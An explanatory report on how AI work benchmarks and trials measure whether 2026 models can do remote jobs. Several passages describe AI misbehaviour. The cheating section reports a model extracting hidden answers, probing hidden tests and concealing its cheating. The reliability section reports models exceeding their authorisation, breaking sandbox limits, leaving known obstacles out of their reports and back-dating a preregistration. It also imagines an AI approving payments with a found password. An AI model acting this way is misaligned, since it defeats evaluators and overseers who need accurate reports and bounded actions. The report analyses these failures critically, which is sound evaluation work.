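An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects in which the AI's work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's.

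The best agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that the professionals charged for all the projects. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the AI deliverables they examined were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualisations.

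Scores rose quickly in 2026. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In the ranking of 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, according to the Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). With 240 projects, the margin of error on the top score is about plus or minus six percentage points, which is small compared with the increase.

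Some of the increase came from a better test setup rather than better models. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little useful software. By July 2026 the testers allowed up to 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional applications, and added a "critic", a separate AI agent that reviews the work and sends it back for revision. The original 2.5% therefore probably understated what the models of 2025 could do. But the setup can't explain the whole increase, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% in the same round of tests as Fable 5, with the same kind of setup and a smaller budget.

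The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI agent, which it had calibrated so that it agreed with people about older models. For GPT-5.5, the AI judge reported an automation rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators reported 6.3%. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to notice this, and AI agents are still bad at that kind of computer use. The AI judge still ranked the AI models roughly correctly, so it may be good enough for tracking which one is ahead.

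The Remote Labor Index covers much less than all remote work. Its final set includes projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They acknowledge that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at the work they left out.

### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval around occupations instead of freelance projects. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 predominantly digital occupations, those with the highest total pay in each of the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote in a spreadsheet.

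GDPval counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance and frequency. Up to 40% of the work in a GDPval occupation can therefore be physical or in person, so an AI could do every digital task without being able to hold the job.

Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 of the tasks for grading. In each comparison, an expert from the same occupation ranked unlabeled work from the AI and a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour, and each task had nine, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from an AI, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

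Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). OpenAI has since written a harder version with longer projects, which it uses internally. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra. Without a starting score, this gain doesn't show how close either model is to a professional.

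Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software, communication between people, or a lot of unwritten knowledge. They also note that the prompt contains the full context of each task, whereas a real worker often has to find out what the task is. Models performed worse when the researchers gave them less context.

### Simulated workplaces

Some tests put the AI inside an imitation company so that it has to find information for itself. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), by Frank Xu and colleagues, simulates a small software firm with its own internal websites and data. The AI gets working copies of a project-management tool, a code repository, a file store and a chat program, according to *TheMCPCompany* (2025). Language models play the other employees, and the AI may have to message them to get what it needs.

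This test scores an AI on the checkpoints it reaches in each task, with partial credit for reaching some of them, rather than by comparing its work with a person's. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) notes that either a fixed program or a language model checks whether the AI has reached each checkpoint. The best agent in Xu and colleagues' paper completed 30% of the tasks by itself, mostly the simpler ones, but the models tested are now several generations old.

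Simulated colleagues are an improvement on a folder of files, but they are easier to work with than human ones. A language model playing the head of finance answers promptly, can draw on everything in its script, and has no other work to do, while a person in that job might take days to reply and answer only part of the question.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), from the company Mercor, contains 480 tasks collected from people in well-paid professions: investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The tasks take place in 33 simulated working environments. The files an AI needs are mixed with duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients, so it has to work out which ones are relevant. In one task, it has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains privacy laws from elsewhere.

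Experts wrote a list of facts that a correct answer must contain, and a language model checks the AI's work against the list. Using an AI judge is safer here than in the Remote Labor Index, because finding a figure in a memo is much easier than inspecting a 3D model. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score at launch, 24.0%. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led with 30%. They also point out that the task writers used language models to make the tasks harder, so the tasks may not be typical of these professionals' work.

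The harness affects scores here too. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents understates models' abilities by making them manage 79 unfamiliar tools. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran the same tasks with a different harness and level of reasoning effort, and warns that its scores can't be compared directly with the public ranking.

| Test | Work in the sample | What the AI's work has to match | Who judges | Best scores |
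|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | The freelancer's finished work | Three people taking a client's view | 2.5% in October 2025, 41.3% in November 2026 |
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | An experienced professional's work | Experts comparing unlabelled work | 47.6% in 2025, 74% in February 2026 |
| TheAgentCompany | Tasks in a simulated software firm | Checkpoints | Programs and language models | 30% in the original paper |
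| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | A list of required facts | A language model | 24.0% in January 2026, 30% in February 2026 |

### How one model scored 71% and 2.5%

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at a high-effort setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. A reader who saw only the GDPval score would think AI was much closer to doing remote work than one who saw only the Remote Labor Index score.

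The evidence that project length explains this is weak, even though the freelance projects take people about four times as long on average. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals, success rates were no lower for the long ones. The models could not transcribe a short piece of music, but they took only minutes to finish some coding projects that would take a person hours.

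The amount of context doesn't explain it either. Brand and Burnham classify both tests as giving the AI only the information it needs, unlike APEX-Agents, which has cluttered folders.

Differences in the kind of work explain more. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and the results are usually documents, spreadsheets or slides. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of video, audio, product design and architecture, where an AI has to produce several consistent files and check how they look or sound. Language models are much better with text than with images and sound. They were also handicapped by Linux computers that couldn't run Photoshop and some of the other programs that professionals use.

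The two tests also set different standards: GDPval graders pick the better piece of work or declare a tie, while Remote Labor Index evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. Suppose an AI writes a price quote with a clearer layout than the professional's but gets one price wrong. A grader might prefer it even though the client couldn't use it. An animation that does everything in the brief but is slightly less attractive than the freelancer's can pass the Remote Labor Index and lose a direct comparison. Acceptability is therefore not always the harder standard, and it is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

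The two benchmarks also use different scales. A score near 50% on GDPval already indicates work of roughly professional quality, because two equally good professionals would each win about half the time, apart from ties. On the Remote Labor Index, a second competent freelancer would presumably satisfy most of the clients and score far above 50%. Fable 5.2's 41.3% there is therefore further below a professional's level than Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% on GDPval was.

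An AI has to do both kinds of work to meet the remote-worker definition, so the lower score matters more. A good score on a sample of tasks can't prove that an AI can do every remote job, but failures on ordinary paid work are strong evidence that it can't, unless the harness caused them.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures how long a task an AI can complete instead of what share of a fixed set. The "time horizon" is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it:

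1. METR collects over 100 self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it uses estimates.
3. It runs the AI agent six times on each task and records the successes and failures.
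4. It fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from how long the task takes a person.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and does the same for 80%.

The curve has roughly this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- P(t) is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t.
- h is the 50% time horizon, because P(t) is one half when t equals h.
- β (beta) sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

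Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The AI has a 33% chance of completing a four-hour task, a 67% chance with a one-hour task and an 80% chance with a half-hour task. Its 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. An employer would usually care more about the 80% horizon, and for many jobs even an 80% success rate is too low. The 99% horizon in this example is about 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

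*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later estimated about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes for the latter. METR (2026) then re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error, but the old and new figures aren't strictly comparable. In June 2026, METR's main estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours.

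The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, and the AI often finishes much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the AI's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

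The human times come from people who are new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a contractor, who might need two hours for something that an employee familiar with the project could do much faster. An eight-hour horizon is therefore less than a day of work for that employee.

The horizon also applies only to the kinds of task METR measures. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tried the method on other fields, such as self-driving and general computer use, and found similar growth but very different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A horizon can't be meaningfully calculated for the Remote Labor Index, because success there doesn't fall as tasks get longer.

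In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks in the original study ranged from one second to 16 hours. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs some tasks on which the model usually fails. If the model succeeds at nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

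### When the AI cheats

METR (2026) ran into another problem when testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its usual harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would decide its score.

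METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | — |

The estimates differ so much because a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of these tasks, so the remaining data are compatible with almost any long horizon. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

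Counting cheating as failure seems right for a test of employability, because an accountant who copies last year's figures into this year's accounts hasn't done the job, even if they could have. But it could underestimate a model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to work out the answer.

### What the tests leave out

None of these tests lasts for months. The longest projects in the Remote Labor Index took people over 100 hours, but the AI works from one brief and hands in one result. An accountant has to keep the same set of books all year, and a careless shortcut in February may not cause trouble until December.

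These tests also don't check whether an AI would learn from colleagues and do its 50th task at a company better than its first. The AI can ask the simulated employees in TheAgentCompany for information, but a real new hire gradually learns what the manager means by "soon", which spreadsheet nobody trusts and which client always pays late.

Tests also mostly lack unclear instructions, because their designers remove ambiguity to grade the results fairly. This could hide a serious weakness. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but a model with this fault could still do well on tests whose prompts spell everything out.

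An AI taking a benchmark also bears no responsibility for its errors. A wrong answer lowers the score by a fraction of a point, whether it is a misspelt heading or a tax return that leads to a $200,000 penalty. Employers expect an employee to notice a mistake like the one in the tax return, report it and help fix it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, which suggests that how an AI handles its serious mistakes should be tested separately.

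Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not mean that AI could replace whole digital jobs. They expect that workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use AI already do.

### A trial period in randomly drawn jobs

Employers already test for most of what these benchmarks omit by hiring somebody for a trial period of a few months. Researchers have begun small experiments in this direction with AI. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher picked tasks from his own job and tried to get the best available agents to do them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. But both experiments cover only one employer,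 and they test individual tasks rather than a whole job.

A fuller test would draw 300 occupations at random from a list of remote occupations in a fixed year, such as 2025. For each one, testers would find two similar vacancies and fill one with the AI and the other with a qualified person. Both would get the same login, handbook and introductory call, and work for three months. Andrew Ng's proposed test is similar, but it lasts only days and leaves the choice of work to a judge.

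The employers would agree in advance that some new hires might be AIs, but the managers wouldn't know which ones. At the end, each manager would decide whether to keep the new hire. An independent specialist would also review the work some months later, because a manager may not notice that a polished report is based on invented figures.

Some of the people would fail as well, so the testers should compare failure rates rather than require the AI to succeed 300 times in a row. If 15% of the people failed, 300 pairs would be enough to detect a difference of about six percentage points. This comparison would show whether the AI is as good as a typical hire, but not whether there are jobs it can never do. To find those, the testers could place several more copies of the AI in each job where it failed. If all the copies failed at a job where most people succeed, that job would count against the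 AI.

The cost would be high but not prohibitive. This estimate assumes that a worker costs $25,000 for three months and that the extra supervision and auditing cost $10,000 per occupation. If the AI costs as much to run as the worker, each occupation costs $60,000 and all 300 cost $18 million. If the AI costs five times as much as the worker, the most the Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows, the total is $48 million. Repeat trials and insurance against expensive mistakes would add to this. A pilot with 30 occupations would cost between $1.8 million and $4.8 million but could support only much weaker conclusions.

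It would be difficult to keep managers from knowing which hires are AIs. They would recognize an AI that returned a week's work in ten minutes, so the testers would have to delay its replies, which would hide one of its real advantages. Video calls would require a convincing artificial face and voice, although a worker's face has little to do with the quality of the accounts. The testers could check whether the disguise worked by asking managers to guess which hires were AIs and seeing whether the guesses were better than chance.

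The test also needs rules about what help each side can get. Many of the people would use chatbots, and banning chatbots would make the comparison less like a real office. Engineers might be tempted to fix the AI's problems behind the scenes, so the testers would have to forbid that help or count it as part of the AI's cost.

The employers who volunteer to test an AI would probably not be typical. Companies with tidy records and patient managers are more likely to take part, and their jobs would be easier for an AI. Hospitals, banks and law firms might refuse because of confidentiality or licensing rules, which would leave a gap in the sample even if the AI could do the work.

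Finally, a failed trial would soon be out of date, because the result would apply only to the model tested. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% between July and November 2026, so a three-month trial that began with July's best model would have ended when much better ones were available. A successful result would stay relevant for longer, because later models could presumably do the job too.

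## Do the AI systems of 2026 meet the definition?

No AI system available in late November 2026 meets the remote-worker definition. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Remote Labor Index, did acceptable work on 41.3% of the test's freelance projects, and an AI that can do any remote job should not fail at more than half of them. Several prominent people still said in 2026 that AGI had arrived. The best systems are much closer to meeting some clauses of the definition than others.

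### The claims and what they rest on

Greg Brockman offered his claim as a personal opinion when GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as leaving readers to decide whether the model qualifies. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, cites a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

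His main evidence was computer use, the model's ability to operate ordinary programs and websites much as a person does. Fortune (2026) reports that he saw this as a possible start of the "AGI era", and that he had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but now thought it had come in pieces. Until recently, programmers had to write a connector between the AI and each program it needed, which Brockman described as a bottleneck. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI says Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records and lay out circuit boards in engineering software. Computer use matters a great deal to the remote-worker definition because an AI with these skills can attempt far more jobs than a chatbot can, but operating the software is only part of doing a job.

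Jensen Huang's evidence was less direct. According to Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, Huang's post cited the rapid progress of AI and the Nvidia hardware that OpenAI had used to train Astra. Neither shows which jobs the model can do. Nvidia sells the hardware and OpenAI sells the model, so it makes sense to look for independent tests of both men's claims.

Some researchers had reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first language models, so his answer doesn't depend on any 2026 release. Ben Goertzel is less impressed. He told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Under the remote-worker definition, an AI that could do everything a professional can do, only faster, would qualify as AGI, so his first point isn't an objection.

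Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, came closest to applying a stated definition. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he asks whether Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He answers "almost", because the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that his definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

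Elon Musk went further on 22 November, writing that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 19th-century conjecture. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk's post named no model and offered no specific evidence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI still can't drive a car in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. Neither argument has much bearing on remote work, because a proof doesn't show that an AI can run a payroll, and driving is physical work, which the remote-worker definition leaves out.

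### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most impressive independent result for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of François Chollet's puzzle test. The test consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes, because someone who tries every button may win without understanding much.

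ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the model, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The difference comes from the harness, which is the software around the model. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the earlier part of a long session, so the model can reuse its previous work.

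These are some of Astra's scores on the part of the test that ARC Prize doesn't publish in full, with the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The article also corrects a widespread comparison, which The Next Web had repeated, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was tested in the Standard harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

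OpenAI had argued before Astra's release that the Standard harness understates what its models can do. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official ranking got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model plays under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But an employer would use a model with whatever memory features its developer supplies, just as an employee may use a filing cabinet. The 99.9% score is therefore more relevant to whether an AI could do a job.

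Astra also learned the games efficiently. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Running in the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even when it could solve the games. This result weakens the old complaint that AI needs enormous amounts of practice to learn, although Astra had an enormous amount of training before it saw the games.

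Despite these scores, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals. In the games, the same move always has the same effect, whereas a supplier may answer the same question differently from one day to the next, and an accountant often has to decide what the goal is before working towards it. The games also do not test whether an AI that learns a company's conventions in January will still follow them in June.

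### Astra against older tests

ARC-AGI-3 covers only a small part of what people have meant by general intelligence. On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra against a much broader set of tests, including the Turing test, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and ten very different tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight of their ten tasks as strong evidence of generality.

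Much of the evidence needed for such a comparison doesn't exist. The AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace test, a test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain. It also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed components of general intelligence.

The existing results are uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. These results show that an AI system can score almost perfectly in mathematics and still often fail at the kind of work that many more people do for a living. They don't prove that Astra is better at mathematics than at office work, because the tests have different scales.

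The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations that describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra then helped formalise and verify it, so the proof is not evidence that Astra could have found it. Which system did the work matters under the Forecasting Research Institute's version of the definition, which requires a single system, but much less under the 2023 version.

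### What workplaces can show

Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2 were closer to giving it a job. He told the model to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople about parks and water projects that were about to get funding. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

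In One Useful Thing, Mollick says the plan would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had produced it at the end of a semester. But he stopped before the business opened because he worried that it would take customers' money without giving them something good in return. He suspects he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week. The trial is good evidence that Fable can plan a small business, but it didn't test whether Fable can run one.

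Mollick also asked Fable for original research. Fable found that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable changes, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little business. Mollick estimates the work would have taken a person months, and he spent less than an hour on it. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. No human has fully checked the results.

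These are one professor's impressions of tasks he chose himself, and no human did the same work for comparison. Epoch AI's trial, which none of the six models passed, covered only one employer. Statistics on AI use or employment would cover more workplaces, but they don't measure whether AI can do any remote job.

Low adoption doesn't prove that an AI can't do the work. OpenAI at first released Astra to only a limited set of business customers, as Fortune reports, so most companies couldn't have used it however good it was. Anthropic by default keeps data from the use of Fable 5.2 for 30 days to monitor safety, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. A law firm might refuse to send clients' files to the model for that reason, even if it drafted contracts perfectly. Other companies may be tied to old software or may not have got round to trying it.

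High usage doesn't prove that an AI can replace people either. Suppose all 1,000 accountants at a firm use AI every day, and it drafts 70% of what they produce. If they still have to check every draft, deal with clients and do the remaining 30%, usage is 100% but the AI isn't doing any accountant's whole job. Counting output can also mislead. A researcher using Fable could generate ten 182-page papers in the time it used to take to write one, without getting any of them published.

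Employment figures are hard to interpret too. If the accounting firm cuts its staff from 1,000 to 800 and does the same amount of work, AI may have made the remaining accountants 25% more productive without being able to do anyone's whole job. If cheaper accounting attracts more clients, the firm might keep all 1,000 accountants despite the productivity gain. High interest rates or a lost client could also reduce hiring.

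### Breadth: not met

To meet the definition, an AI has to succeed at virtually every remote job, and scores on tests of work are far too low for that. In Anthropic's comparison on AutomationBench, the best score was 53.9%, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Better harnesses will probably raise these scores, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, but a harness would have to turn failure into success on more than half of the Remote Labor Index projects for an AI to meet the definition.

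A score of 41.3% does not mean that Fable 5.2 can do 41.3% of remote jobs. If it fails at some projects in every occupation, it may be unable to do any whole job. Nobody has tested enough projects in each occupation to find out.

The available versions can also do less than the underlying models. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, because people could use its full abilities to cause serious harm. A company using it for a biologist's computer work might therefore get weaker results unless Anthropic had approved the company for fuller access. This restriction doesn't count against the model under a definition based on capability, but it is more of a problem under the Forecasting Research Institute's version, which requires the system to be commercially available.

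The largest gap in the evidence is about work with people. Mollick deliberately left it out of his definition, and the main tests also leave most of it out. An AI might be good at calming angry customers or managing a team, but its scores for making spreadsheets and reports can't establish that.

### Quality: met for some work

The best systems now do some writing, analysis and programming at a professional level. From a single request, Fable 5.2 made a video that Mollick judged to be as good as what a human expert could make with code alone. By February, experts had rated GPT-5.2 Pro's work on GDPval as good as or better than a professional's in 74% of comparisons.

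This is enough to meet Altman's standard of a median coworker in some kinds of work, but it doesn't show that AI meets the Forecasting Research Institute's standard of a professional at the 90th percentile. Mollick judged Fable's research paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students but not yet publishable, and most good economists publish papers. To test the higher standard, researchers would have to collect work from many professionals in each occupation, rank it, and see where the AI's work falls. GDPval comes closest to this, but it compares the AI with individual experts and doesn't measure how those experts rank in their field.

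The remaining faults are often faults of judgement. Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version, a 15-week course website with tests, was accurate but joyless. The next was a children's game in which the player rang bells. Mollick and other AI systems checked the work and found no major factual errors. An editor would still have rejected both versions, although Mollick arguably hadn't specified clearly enough what he wanted.

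### Cost: probably met for many tasks

Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Input that the system has stored from an earlier step costs $0.20 per million tokens when the model reads it again.

Suppose a project requires the model to read 20 million tokens, 18 million of them repeats, and to write 2 million. The new tokens cost $16 to read, the repeats $3.60, and the writing $80, about $100 in total. If only 41.3% of attempts produced acceptable work, the running cost per acceptable project would be about $240. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost the client $200, so the Forecasting Research Institute's rule of five times the human cost would set a limit of $1,000, well above the model's running cost.

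That calculation depends on assumed amounts of text, and it leaves out the cost of having a person find the 41.3% of attempts that are acceptable. If that person charges $50 to inspect each attempt, checking adds about $120 per acceptable project. Retrying also doesn't help with projects that the AI can never do.

AI can also cost much more than a person. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed. The $18,817 it spent on Astra's best run would have paid people to complete more than 1,000 games, far more than the test contains. ARC Prize notes that most of the human fee pays for people's time and willingness to take part, but an employer has to pay for those too. It is unknown whether AI meets the cost clause across all remote occupations, because nobody has published the full cost of running and supervising it in each one.

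### Autonomy: days at a time, but not yet months

Anthropic says its own testing showed that Fable 5.2 could work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents (copies of itself or other models that each handle part of the work). If that holds outside Anthropic's tests, the model needs much less supervision per task than a new graduate.

Most jobs last much longer than a few days. Mollick's guess that the newsletter business would need a few hours of human work a week is encouraging, since a manager may easily spend that long on a new employee. But the business never opened, so he couldn't see how the model would handle late payments, unhappy customers or a change in how cities publish their agendas. In the Auden project, the model fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but it had not found any of them itself. This suggests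 that a supervisor would have to check all of the work.

The AI systems of 2026 therefore partly meet the autonomy clause for projects that last days, though most of the evidence comes from the developer. There is no evidence that they meet it for jobs that last months.

### Reliability: not established

In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model. The company said the update wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

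Almost every job requires staying within one's authority. Suppose a company asks an AI accountant to prepare payments for the finance director to approve, but the AI finds the director's password in a shared folder and approves the payments itself. Even if every payment were correct, the company would probably dismiss a person who did this, because nobody had checked the payments and the next set might be wrong. An AI that sometimes exceeds its authority can't safely hold the job, even if it has the skills to do excellent work.

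This kind of reliability can also get worse from one version to the next. TechSpot describes a test that OpenAI based on an earlier incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI was dissatisfied with the next version of Astra in the same general area. An employer would have to check the system again after every update, which is rarely necessary with a human employee.

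OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most such tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newer models go beyond set limits in tests far less often than its older ones, but still do so occasionally.

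AI systems can also fail to follow ordinary instructions. Mollick asked Fable to preregister its study of company fees, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods before seeing the results. Fable never published the plans outside the project folder, and it wrote some of them after it already had earlier results. A reader who believed the study was preregistered would trust its findings too much.

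Even a low failure rate can be serious when an AI works quickly and runs as many copies. If an AI does 20 tasks a day and exceeds its authority in 1% of them, it will do so about once a week, and 10,000 copies will do so about 2,000 times a day. People also exceed their authority, hide mistakes and skip steps, so the fair standard is how often people do these things in the same job. Researchers would need to measure both rates in ordinary work, where neither the person nor the AI suspects a test.

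## How much do forecasts of AGI depend on the definition?

As of 2026, no AI system meets the remote-worker definition. Published median forecasts for AGI, or for something close to it, range from 2028 to 2116. A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they are predicting different events.

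### Three forecasters and one question

In a 2023 debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil all defined AGI as AI able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time. Their median forecasts were 4, 13 and 40 years, or roughly 2027 for Kokotajlo, 2036 for Cotra and 2063 for Erdil. The definition can't explain the 36-year gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil unless they read its wording differently.

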